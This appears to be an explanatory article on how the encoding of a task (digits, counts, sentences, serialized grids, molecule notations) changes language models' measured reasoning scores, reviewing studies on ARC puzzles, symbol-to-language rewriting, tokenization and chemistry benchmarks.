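# How Input Encoding Changes Measured Reasoning in Large Language Models

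## One task, several encodings

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Many recent models also accept images. Researchers test how well these models reason by giving them puzzles, questions about tables, and planning problems. The same problem can usually be presented in several ways, such as bare digits, a formal notation, sentences, or an image. The choice can change a model's score by tens of points, even though the problem stays the same.

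In one simple puzzle, the solver sees a row of eight cells, all black except for a block of three blue ones, and a second row in which the block sits one cell further to the right. From a few such pairs, the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new row. Such puzzles come from 1D-ARC, a set of one-row problems that *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced for testing language models. *Speak It Out* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses one as its opening example of a problem stated in symbols. Here is a single pair written four ways, with 0 for black and 1 for blue.

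| Written as | Input row | Output row |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Counts | two 0s, three 1s, three 0s | three 0s, three 1s, two 0s |
| A sentence | In a row of eight cells, cells 3, 4 and 5 are blue and the rest are black. | In a row of eight cells, cells 4, 5 and 6 are blue and the rest are black. |
| Arbitrary marks | % % @ @ @ % % % | % % % @ @ @ % % |

An *encoding* is the string or picture in which a model receives a task's content. The digits and the arbitrary marks are *symbol-only encodings*, which consist of digits, brackets or other marks, with no words that describe the content. The counts and the sentence are *natural-language encodings*, which state the same content in ordinary words, although the counts keep the digits as names for the two colours. A drawing of the row would be a fifth encoding.

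The rule is the same in all four encodings, but a model works from the string, and the changes it has to make to the string differ. In the digits, one 0 disappears from the right end and another appears at the left. In the counts, the first number goes up by one and the last goes down by one. In the sentence, each of the three cell numbers goes up by one. Someone who thinks only of a block sliding along a row may not notice that these are different operations.

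The pair in the table also fits a second rule, reversing the whole row, because the block happens to start one cell left of where its mirror image would start. This wrong rule is fairly easy to spot in the counts, where the first and last phrases swap places. A second pair, 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 becoming 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, rules it out, which is why these puzzles always come with several demonstrations.

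### Conversion, and what it can lose

*Conversion* means rewriting an input from one encoding into another. It is rule-based if a fixed program does it and model-written if a language model does it on request. Wang, Cheng and colleagues use both. Their program for row puzzles merges neighbouring cells of the same colour and counts them, much as in the counts above. For the model-written version, they ask the model to describe the sequence in its own words.

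A conversion is *lossless* if the original input can be rebuilt exactly from the result, and *lossy* otherwise. All the rewritings in the table are lossless if the reader knows the key (black is 0, % is 0, and so on). The description "two black cells, then a block of three blue cells" is accurate but lossy, because it leaves out how many black cells come after the block. A solver who read such a description for every demonstration could still discover that the block moves one cell to the right, but couldn't write the answer, because the answer must have the right length.

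Wang, Cheng and colleagues replaced the digits with the description when a program had produced it, because the two were equivalent. When a model had produced the description, they kept the digits and added the description to them, in case the model had left something out or made a mistake.

### What reaches the model

A model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not as cells or letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, units often a few characters long, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Microsoft's *What are tokens?* shows "hamburger" split into "ham", "bur" and "ger", while the short and common word "pear" remains a single token. A token of English text averages roughly three to four characters, according to Real Python's glossary entry *token*. Models that accept pictures turn those into tokens too.

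So a model receives the four versions of the puzzle as four different sequences, probably of different lengths. Any relation between them has to come from the model's training. With grids, token boundaries and the order of the lines can also distort the layout.

### ARC tasks

Much of the work on encodings uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a larger, two-dimensional relative of the row puzzle. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test for both people and machines. An ARC task contains a few demonstration pairs (3.3 on average in the original set), each with an input grid and an output grid, and usually one test input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten symbols. The solver has to infer the rule and construct the test input's output grid from scratch, including its height and width, and the answer counts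 only if every cell is right.

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original version of the benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks in the same format. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which uses turn-based environments on a 64×64 grid and has no stated goal. The puzzles relevant to encoding are mostly the static ones in the first two versions.

ARC Prize's *Official Guide* illustrates the format with a toy task. The first demonstration turns the grid [[1, 0], [0, 0]] into [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Each inner pair of brackets is one row, so the input is a 2×2 grid with one coloured cell, and the output fills the grid with that colour. Two more demonstrations do the same with a 4 and a 6 in a different corner. The test input is [[0, 0], [0, 8]], and the correct answer is [[8, 8], [8, 8]].

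ARC has had two encodings from the start. Sébastien Ferré (2021) notes in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* that the ten colours are digits in the data files and actual colours in the web interface. People usually see the coloured grid, while a language model normally gets rows of the integers 0 to 9, which an evaluator has copied from the file or printed line by line. Writing a grid or table as a single string of characters is called *serialization*, and it can be done in several ways. Xu and colleagues wrote each cell as either a digit or a colour word, tried separating cells with a comma, a vertical bar or nothing, and ended each row with a line break.

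The mapping between colours and integers is arbitrary, and ARC Prize lets users choose it. Under the benchmark's conventions, then, consistently replacing one set of symbols with another, as in the fourth row of the table, does not change the task.

### Reading, inferring, answering

A model that gets a task right has normally done three things. *Reading* means recovering the content from the tokens, such as how long the row is, which cells are blue, and where the block starts and stops. *Inferring* means finding the rule the demonstrations share. *Answering* means applying that rule to the test input and writing the result in the required form.

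Suppose the test row is 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 and the correct answer is 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0. A model that misreads the block as five cells long might answer 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0, which is a reading error. A model that has settled on the mirror rule answers 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0, which is an inference error. A model that reads the row and infers the rule correctly but drops the last cell while writing answers 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. All three answers score zero, as does a reply that explains the rule perfectly in prose when the scorer expects a grid. For example, EvalScope's *arc agi 2* states that the ARC-AGI-2 set-up in the evaluation tool EvalScope requires the answer as a JSON array (JSON is a common text format for data) and an exact match in shape and in every value.

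Xu and colleagues make nearly the same division, into the abilities to abstract, reason and execute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, count four steps: perceiving the demonstrations, inducing the rule, perceiving the test input, and applying the rule to it. They class applying the rule as reasoning, whereas the three-way split puts it under answering. The difference hardly matters for a one-cell shift, but it might for a rule with many steps, because a model could state the rule correctly and still make a mistake in carrying it out.

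The steps depend on one another. A model that has misread the demonstrations is looking for a rule in the wrong data, and will usually not find the right one. If one ignores lucky hits, the chance of solving a task is a product:

P(solved) = P(reads correctly) × P(infers the rule, given correct reading) × P(answers correctly, given both)

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let a model read 60% of tasks correctly in one encoding, infer the rule in 90% of those, and answer correctly in 95% of what remains. It scores 51%. Now change the encoding so that it reads 95% correctly and leave the other two figures alone. The score becomes 81%, and the model is no better at finding rules than it was before. (Lucky hits do happen. The mirror rule would have earned full marks on the row in the table.)

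Writing out the answer can also cause failures when only a perfect grid counts. A model that writes each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 90-cell grid without a mistake about 91% of the time, but a 30×30 grid only about 41% of the time. Real errors are surely not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the risk grows with size.

Even so, people normally read a score on such a benchmark as evidence about inference, and for human solvers this is reasonable. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, rather than accumulated knowledge, so he tried to make everything else easy or useless. The tasks involve no language or pictures of real objects, and rely only on what he took to be close to innate: a sense of objects and goals, counting with small numbers, and elementary geometry. Every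 task is unique, so remembering an old solution should not help. He allowed three attempts per test input, partly because a solver might make a mechanical slip when entering the grid. If a person with good eyesight fails under those conditions, the most likely explanation is that they did not find the rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation interprets the record of AI systems the same way. It considers the ARC-AGI-1 results of OpenAI's o1 and o3 the first demonstration of fluid intelligence in systems built on language models.

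That interpretation needs reading and answering to be nearly free for the model as well, and the design of the tasks does not guarantee it. Wang, Huang and colleagues print one ARC puzzle both as a coloured picture and as serialized lists, and observe that people find the lists far harder. What makes reading effortless for a human solver is the picture, and a model that receives rows of integers does without it. (Whether a model would do better with the picture is a separate question.)

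### Encoding sensitivity and elicitation

*Encoding sensitivity* is how much a model's score changes when only the encoding changes. If a model solves 40 of 100 row puzzles written as digits and 70 of the same 100 written as counts, its sensitivity across those two encodings is 30 points.

To change only the encoding, an experimenter has to keep the tasks, instructions, number of attempts and scoring fixed. The conversion also has to be lossless, or the second test is no longer of the same task. The form of the answer is harder to keep fixed. If the experimenter converts the expected answer along with the question, so that the model replies in counts, then answering has changed as well as reading. If the experimenter requires digits throughout, a model that was given counts has to translate its answer at the end. I doubt an experimenter can avoid both problems, so it helps to know which option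 they chose.

A small sensitivity is not good news in itself, either. A model that solves nothing in any encoding has a sensitivity of zero.

*Elicitation* is the process by which an evaluator tries to get a model's best possible performance, using prompts, tools and formats. It matters most in tests of whether a model could do something dangerous, because a low score can be falsely reassuring. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that one reason to do elicitation well is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that issues guidance for third-party evaluators, lists elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation.

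It remains unsettled how much effort evaluators should put into raising a model's score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the standard on misuse, saying that evaluators should look for the score a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach with further training, better prompts or more computation per answer. It also concedes that there is no clear stopping point, since some further improvement is always possible.

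Rewriting the input is one of the easier things an evaluator can try, because it needs no training and no access to the inside of the model. But if a model fails on the digits and succeeds on the counts, a program has done the counting for it. That may be a serious objection to a claim about the model's own reasoning, but it is a much weaker objection to an estimate of what someone could do with the model, because that person can run the program too.

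## Rewriting symbols as sentences

If a model handles bare symbols badly, one remedy is to put them into words before asking the question. Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed this method in January 2024 and called it *symbol-to-language*, or S2L. They tested it on number rows, brackets, molecules, emojis, tables and tweets, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and OpenChat 7B, a small model with downloadable weights. Current models are far stronger, so the scores below don't show what models can do now. The method is still in use, however, and it still raises the question of how much of the task the rewriting has already done.

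### The method

Let q_s be a question containing the symbols s₁ to s_m, let M be the model, and let ⊕ join two pieces of text. Asking the question directly gives the response R = M(q_s). A common variant adds a prompt p, such as "Let's think step by step", which gives R = M(q_s ⊕ p). S2L changes q_s itself in two stages.

In the first stage, each symbol sᵢ becomes a piece of text lᵢ. A model can write that text from a short request p_s2l followed by the symbol: lᵢ = M(p_s2l ⊕ sᵢ). A few lines of code can also produce it for number rows, as can the Unicode dictionary for emojis. Rules and dictionaries need little compute and add no made-up details, but someone must already have built one for the symbols in question.

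In the second stage the text goes into the question, in one of two ways:

- Substitution: R = M(q_l), where q_l has lᵢ in place of every sᵢ.
- Appending: R = M(q_s⊕l), where q_s⊕l keeps every sᵢ and adds lᵢ after it.

Replacing the symbols with sentences also changes the expected answer, so a model given counts must answer in counts. Appending the sentences makes the prompt longer but keeps the original as a safeguard.

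### Row puzzles and exact counts

Wang, Cheng and colleagues used the three families of one-row 1D-ARC puzzles in which a block moves one, two or three cells forward. The table gives GPT-4's scores as percentages, each based on 60 problems. In each pair, the first score is from asking directly and the second is from adding the step-by-step prompt.

| Shift | Demonstrations | Digits | Digits plus GPT-4's own descriptions | Counts from a program, no digits |
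|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 3 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 90.0 / 95.0 | 96.7 / 96.7 |
| 1 cell | 4 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| 2 cells | 3 | 48.3 / 55.0 | 48.3 / 38.3 | 88.3 / 86.7 |
| 2 cells | 4 | 46.7 / 50.0 | 56.7 / 46.7 | 96.7 / 88.3 |
| 3 cells | 3 | 35.0 / 36.7 | 38.3 / 43.3 | 48.3 / 50.0 |
| 3 cells | 4 | 45.0 / 41.7 | 48.3 / 48.3 | 60.0 / 66.7 |
| Average | | 59.7 / 61.1 | 62.2 / 60.5 | 81.6 / 81.4 |

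With only 60 problems, the standard error of a score, roughly the size of error to expect from luck in the choice of problems, is √(p(1 − p)/60), or about 6 points when the score p is near 50%. For the difference between two such scores it is about 9 points, so a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. The program's counts show larger gains than that on every two-cell comparison (32 to 50 points) and on one of the four three-cell comparisons (from 41.7 to 66.7). The rise from 90 to 100 on the one-cell shift is borderline, because the standard error is smaller for scores near 100%. The other one-cell gains could easily be chance.

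The averages are firmer, because each pools 360 answers and the standard error of a difference falls to about 3 points. The program's gain of 21.9 points is then far outside chance, while GPT-4's own descriptions, at plus 2.5 and minus 0.6, did nothing detectable. In one cell they seem to have done harm: on the two-cell shift with three demonstrations and step-by-step prompting, the score fell from 55.0% to 38.3%, which is ten problems out of 60. That drop is just under two standard errors. (All these estimates treat the two scores as independent. The encodings share the same problems, so a comparison problem by problem would be sharper.)

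Wang, Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to *precise information*, since language models count badly and the program counts for them. GPT-4's results fit this explanation, but the two kinds of description differed in more than accuracy. The program's text replaced the digits, while the model's text was added to them. The program also used one fixed phrasing, whereas GPT-4 described one row as starting with "four zeros, followed by five threes" and the next as consisting of "five 0s, followed by five 3s". The study had no condition that appended the program's counts to the digits, which would have separated these causes.

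The weaker models complicate things further. GPT-3.5, asked directly, went from 37.8% on digits to 46.4% with its own descriptions and 44.7% with the program's counts. OpenChat went from 32.2% to 40.3% and 33.3%. For these two, exact counts were no better than home-made ones, and for OpenChat they were worse. Perhaps keeping the digits helped, or perhaps a weak model gets little out of a correct count. (OpenChat's step-by-step scores repeat its direct scores to the decimal, here and on the brackets, so they are best treated as one measurement.)

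### What the counting program has already solved

Take the puzzle from the opening section, in which 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. The program's counts turn a row into three numbers: the cells before the block, in it, and after it. The pair is now (2, 3, 3) → (3, 3, 2). The second demonstration, 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 becoming 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, is (1, 2, 5) → (2, 2, 4). For a shift of k cells the rule is

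(a, b, c) → (a + k, b, c − k)

and with k = 1, "move right" has become "add one to the first number and subtract one from the last".

A solver who starts from the digits has to notice which neighbouring marks belong together, find where the block begins, and count the cells on either side before having anything like (2, 3, 3) to compare. The program supplies the sense of objects and the counting that Chollet expected solvers to bring to ARC themselves. GPT-4 still has to spot which numbers changed and repeat the change, but its reply is easier to write because a copying slip can't leave "three 0s" one cell short.

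The description also happens to suit the block-shift rule. If the rule were "turn the fifth cell red, whatever it holds", a solver reading digits would only have to change the fifth one, while a solver reading counts would have to add up run lengths until they reached five, then split that run. Wang, Cheng and colleagues had a fair reason to choose merging and counting, because language models and people tend to describe rows that way. But they tested it on block shifts, where it is close to ideal, so the gain of 21.9 points may not carry over to other row puzzles.

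However, counting can't have been the only difficulty with the three-cell shift. Even with the program's counts, GPT-4 scored 48% to 67% on it, compared with 87% to 97% on the two-cell shift, which is the same operation with a different k.

One precaution is to stop the converter from seeing the input and output together. Wang, Huang and colleagues, working with puzzles given as pictures, had a model describe each picture in isolation, so that no description could contain the rule. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13% when it had its own isolated descriptions as well as the pictures. However, the converter can still choose terms that make the rule easy. The counting program also works on one row at a time, so it would satisfy this precaution.

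The describer's skill can also matter a great deal. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran a second test, ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, scored 22.0% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions, though it drew the conclusions itself in all three cases. GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) roughly measures how much of a model's work a converter can do. The converter is a program that describes each game screen to a model playing ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Banwait graded several versions of the description against a 28-point answer key written beforehand. A version that listed cells and objects earned 3 points. Adding guesses about each object's role (player, goal, move counter) raised the score to 20, and adding computed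 relations, such as which places are reachable, raised it to 25. So "describing the screen" can mean staying close to the raw grid or supplying most of what a player would otherwise have to find out. The second approach is also riskier, because on 23 further games the geometry was always right but the role guesses were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Banwait's program therefore labels them as guesses and suggests a move to test each one.

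### Brackets and alignment

The bracket experiment is cleaner, because the rewriting computes almost nothing. The model gets a string of brackets and has to supply the ones that close it, so the answer to "{(" is ")}". Wang, Cheng and colleagues gave it between one and five solved examples, from which it had to infer the task. For S2L, a model named each of the eight marks, and the names replaced the marks in both question and answer, so "[" became "open square bracket". The renaming doesn't merge or count the brackets, so the solver still has to work out the nesting.

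GPT-4's average score across the five settings rose from 82.5% to 92.0%, GPT-3.5's from 75.8% to 85.6%, and OpenChat's from 5.3% to 35.7%. With 500 questions per setting, the standard error of a score is at most about 2 points. GPT-4's gains ranged from 6.4 points with five examples to 17.6 points with one example, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The proposed explanation is *alignment*. The words "open" and "close" indicate which marks belong together, and the bare marks don't. GPT-4 accidentally provided a small test of this by naming "<" and ">" "less than" and "greater than", which the experimenters left unchanged. One of the four bracket types therefore lacked the words "open" and "close", but the average score still rose by 9.5 points. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the other three types kept their labels, and "less" and "greater" are also opposites.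 Scores for each bracket type would have been more informative.

The effect may also come from tokenization. A tokenizer can merge neighbouring brackets into one token, which hides the boundary between them, and spelling out their names separates them. Putting spaces between the brackets, or naming them with unrelated words like "lamp" and "river", would show whether "open" and "close" contribute anything beyond separation. Without such a control, alignment is only a plausible explanation.

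### Emojis, tweets and the words in the answer

The third explanation is *co-occurrence*, meaning that the rewritten text contains words that often appear near the answer, or even the answer itself. In the emoji task, the model rates 150 emojis on eight emotions, and its score is the correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. An emoji whose Unicode name is "angry face" needs little further thought when the question is about anger, so here too the converter has done part of the task, this time by looking up the emoji's name.

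With Unicode names, GPT-4's correlation rose only slightly, from 0.724 to 0.745, while GPT-3.5's rose from 0.510 to 0.605 and OpenChat's from 0.209 to 0.339. If shared words caused the gains, the gains should be largest for emotions that the names mention outright. The results fit that pattern loosely at best. GPT-4 gained almost nothing on anger (0.855 to 0.856), where it had little room to improve, and gained most on surprise (0.531 to 0.616). OpenChat gained a lot on fear and sadness but lost the small correlation it had on surprise.

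For tweets, a model rewrote abbreviations, slang and emojis in plain words, and the prompt included this version after the original. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 89.4% to 90.3% at classifying 2,104 tweets as positive or negative, and from 86.2% to 87.1% at judging attitudes to Donald Trump in 777 tweets. Both gains could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 gained more on the first task, 6.2 points, presumably because GPT-4 already understood abbreviations such as "LMAO". On tables, the remaining kind of input, GPT-4 gained two to four points.

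### Molecules

Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, which use letters and symbols to represent atoms and bonds. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The benchmark paper *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) lists several reasons why language models handle these strings poorly: the strings leave out hydrogen atoms, one molecule can have many valid strings, and tokenizers split them at chemically meaningless points. Wang, Cheng and colleagues took three yes/no tasks from that benchmark and appended either a model's answer to "What does the following SMILES represent?" or a systematic name from a translation program. Systematic names follow the rules of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, and spell out the structure, as in "dichloromethane".

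The largest gains came on BBBP, which asks whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. When GPT-4 was asked directly, its score rose from 40.2% to 53.0% with its own descriptions and to 58.8% with the translator's names. GPT-3.5's score rose from 24.6% to 53.8% with the names. On BACE, which asks whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, GPT-4's score rose by 0.2 points with the names.

If these figures are accuracies, guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5's 24.6% would then mean it was systematically wrong, and an extra sentence that merely made it say "yes" more often could have produced much of the gain. The quality of the descriptions is also doubtful. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models before the first reasoning models scored near zero at writing a molecule's systematic name from its SMILES string. GPT-4's descriptions didn't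 have to be full names, but many were probably wrong, and its score still rose by 12.8 points. The translator may also be unreliable, since the S2L paper's own illustration turns CCCO, which is propan-1-ol, into "Propionylo".

A better-controlled study, *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025), supports part of the result. It gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405b and Mistral Large 2 the same molecules in five notations, one at a time. Guessing scores 50 on its measure whatever the mix of labels, which removes the worry about "yes" answers. Without examples in the prompt, systematic names beat SMILES on BBBP for all four models, by 5 to 8 points. On BACE, names raised Gemini's score by 13 points, lowered GPT-4o's by 6 and hardly changed the other two. Across all five tasks, names were reliably better.

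InChI also helped, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that language is what helps. InChI is another line notation, and its string for dichloromethane, 1S/CH2Cl2/c2-1-3/h1H2, does not resemble a sentence. But it states the number of atoms of each kind, which SMILES leaves the reader to count, so the first explanation, that explicit counts help, is again possible. Baker and colleagues tested it by asking the models to count atoms. The models were almost perfect with InChI, right about 40% of the time with names, and worse with SMILES. However, counting a molecule's atoms correctly was correlated with better predictions on only one of the five tasks, predicting the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water. On the other four, the correlation was close to zero. Exact counts may explain the results on the row puzzles, where the rule is about counts, but may explain little about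 the results on tasks such as predicting whether a drug reaches the brain.

Co-occurrence is a better explanation here. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven models what 896 approved drugs are used for. Qwen2.5-14B answered 1.3% correctly from the SMILES string, 37.8% from the drug's everyday name, and 37.6% when the name followed the string. The models had evidently learned the uses together with the names. Even for the 62 drugs that ChemDFM-v2.0, a chemistry model, could name from the string, it gave the right use 3.2% of the time from the string and 40.3% from the name.

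Saadi and Wang then appended the wrong drug's name to the molecule's string. Qwen2.5-14B identified the molecule by the wrong name 81.1% of the time. It gave that other drug's use in 35.9% of cases, almost as often as when it saw the name alone (37.8%). But it still followed the string when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, and answered correctly 84.9% of the time. Keeping the original symbols therefore helps protect against a bad description when the answer can be worked out from the symbols, but does little for facts the model recalls by name. On the benzene question, the seven models scored 13 to 28 points lower with everyday names than with strings.

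That may also explain a contrary result on BBBP itself. *Automated Molecular Concept Generation and Labeling with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SMILES strings did better there than molecule names, and attributes this to the less familiar names in larger datasets. A model can recall few facts about a molecule from a name that was rare in its training data.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the row-puzzle comparison on a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. There is reason to expect a smaller effect, because such a model can do the rewriting itself. In a trace printed in *Critical Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model checking whether a string of brackets balances copies the string out with spaces, numbers the brackets, tracks them on a stack, loses count and starts again. *Fluid Representations in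 Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that a model's internal representations of arbitrary names adapted to the problem as it reasoned. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* reports that o3-mini correctly named about 80% of the molecules in a test set from SMILES at its medium and high reasoning settings, and about 33% at its low one.

The effect persists. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine notations on 16 models, including reasoning models, and found that no notation was best on every task. For matching a molecule to a written description, systematic names were best or tied for best on all 16 models. For questions about structure, the best inputs were usually CML and MolJSON, which list every atom and bond in markup. When the task was to count the hydrogen atoms a molecule can donate in hydrogen bonds,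 accuracy rose from 30% with SMILES to 79% with CML for the small Qwen3-4B, and from 81% to 98% for GPT-5.4-Mini.

These results also weaken a main reason Wang, Cheng and colleagues gave for S2L, that models find symbols hard because they have seen too few of them. MolJSON dates from April 2026, after the release of every model in the comparison, yet it came second overall. SMILES is very common in training data but was rarely the best choice. Qwen3-4B also wrote shorter chains of reasoning when given the long, explicit notations, as one would expect if the converter had done some of the work the model otherwise does.

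A model that converts its own input must be able to write the target form correctly. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 converted SMILES into MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, but into systematic names only 43.5% of the time. Symbols can also be a better input than words. *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting Elicits Planning in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models did better at spatial planning after condensing wordy scene descriptions into symbols, the reverse of S2L.

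Much recent work on grid puzzles keeps the digits and trains the model on them. *DiARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) used this approach, with no sentences in the input, to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 0.63% to 97.0%. A version trained with the same method reached only 46% on the one-row puzzles, which look much easier. Training on digits can also make a model depend on them, and *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may have happened to GPT-5.2. For such a model, a rewriting that would have helped GPT-4 might well lower the score.

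## How a grid is read once it is flattened into text

Writing a one-row puzzle as a line of digits does not change which cells are neighbours. A full ARC grid has up to 30 rows, which a language model receives one after another as a single sequence. Side-by-side neighbours stay close together in that sequence, but a cell and the one below it are a full row's length apart.

Take a grid 20 cells wide, with a comma between cells and a line break after each row, and suppose that every digit, comma and line break is one token. A row then takes 20 + 19 + 1 = 40 tokens, and the cell in row r and column c is token number

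40(r − 1) + 2c − 1

Its right-hand neighbour comes 2 tokens later and the cell below it comes 40 tokens later. A horizontal bar of five cells fits into 9 tokens. The same bar standing upright stretches over 161 tokens, and only five of them are the bar. Other formats change the numbers but not the pattern:

| Format of a 20-column grid, one character per token | Tokens to the right-hand neighbour | Tokens to the cell below | Tokens spanned by an upright bar of five |
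|---|---|---|---|
| Digits run together, line breaks | 1 | 21 | 85 |
| Digits with commas, line breaks | 2 | 40 | 161 |
| JSON lists | 2 | 42 | 169 |

All three formats are lossless, and these models are transformers, which can compare any two tokens in their input at any distance. The difficulty is identifying which two to compare. A cell and the one below it are 40 tokens apart in this grid but 24 in a comma-separated grid 12 cells wide, and the input and output of a single task can have different widths. So a model has to work out the width of each grid and keep count, which a person looking at the picture doesn't need to do. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in nested lists, where vertical neighbours can be dozens of tokens apart. Writing the grid column by column would bring vertical neighbours together but push horizontal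 ones apart.

### Digits that share a token

These distances are correct only if each digit is one token, but some tokenizers merge digits. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, ran a small grid through OpenAI's tokenizer. It split rows without separators into tokens such as 123, 100 and 189, but gave each digit its own token when spaces or commas separated them.

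Merging several cells into one token shortens the sequence but hides the individual cells. Suppose a tokenizer splits each row of the opening section's puzzle into groups of three digits from the left. The input row 00111000 becomes 001, 110, 00, and the output row 00011100 becomes 000, 111, 00. The block has moved one cell, but the two rows share only their last token. To recognise the move, the model must have learned which digits each token stands for.

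An early comparison by Xu and colleagues fits this account. GPT-4 solved 5 of 50 ARC tasks when the digits had no separators and 11 when they were separated by vertical bars. When the prompt also contained two worked examples, it solved 9 and 12. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain either difference.

Merged digits need not be a problem in newer set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's tokenizer gives ARC-AGI-3 grids about one token per character. However, each frame is 64 cells wide, so a cell and the one below it are still at least 64 tokens apart.

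### The same task, turned on its side

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of line order directly in 2023. They began with 50 easy ARC tasks that ARGA, a simple search program, could already solve. GPT-4 solved 13 of them from text grids but correctly explained only three of those.

They suspected that GPT-4 lost track of objects whose cells were scattered through the text. To test this, they gave it three kinds of task, each in two versions that differed only by a quarter turn. The objects lay along the rows in one version and ran down the columns in the other. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved, first from the grid and then from a list of objects.

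| Task | Grid, along rows | Grid, upright | Object list, along rows | Object list, upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

This is the cleanest evidence that line order matters, at least for GPT-4. A quarter turn doesn't change the colours, the number of cells or the difficulty of the rule, and chance can't explain a fall from 46 to 1. But the turn also applies to the answer grid, so GPT-4 may have failed at writing upright objects as well as reading them.

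The 1D-ARC benchmark tests the same suspicion with one-row tasks, in which every object is an unbroken run of characters. If scattered objects were the trouble, these tasks should be easier. Some were. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 one-cell shifts and 30 of 50 tasks that involved removing stray cells, but only 12 of 50 three-cell shifts and 14 of 50 tasks that involved recolouring blocks by size. Since a single row needs no flattening, GPT-4 must have had other difficulties as well.

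For the object lists, ARGA divided each grid into objects, and a program wrote out each object's attributes, in the best version as JSON. This list replaced the grid, and GPT-4 answered with a list too. Its score on the 50 easy tasks rose from 13 to 23, and this time it explained 20 of the 23 correctly. On the three-cell shift it went from 12 to 49 out of 50. (The run-length counts in the previous section left GPT-4 far lower on that shift, so the kind of description seems to matter a lot, although the two studies also used different prompts.)

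The gain from 13 to 23 overstates the method's benefit. ARGA has several ways of dividing a grid into objects, and Xu and colleagues used whichever one ARGA selected as best for solving each task, so the converter had already done part of the inference. They credit the result to ARGA and the language model together. On all 400 public training tasks, many of which ARGA can't solve, the object lists raised GPT-4's score only from 81 to 97. On the easy tasks, adding the relations between objects to the JSON list lowered the score from 23 to 16.

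### Success against grid size

In a larger grid, vertical neighbours are further apart in the text, and the model has more cells to read and write. Mikel Bober-Irizar's *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, published days after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, sorted ARC tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 solved many of the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. For o3, the limit was perhaps 4,096 cells.

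People's success, by contrast, did not depend on the size of the grid in an earlier study where about ten paid online workers tried each task. o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest.

Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, which lies between the two limits. A model that fails above 512 cells will therefore score poorly, however good it is at finding rules. Once a model can handle somewhat larger grids, its score will rise sharply, even if it is no better at finding rules. He therefore argued that ARC had understated the reasoning of earlier models and may have overstated the jump to o3. ARC Prize, by contrast, treats that jump as evidence of fluid intelligence.

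Large tasks might also have harder rules, so he changed only the size. He took 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had solved on the first try, and doubled every row and column. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some drop was to be expected, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. But o1-mini had already solved these 39 tasks once before, as part of a set of 57 it solved in ARC Prize's tests, so it had repeated its success on 68% of that set. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 again at their original size.

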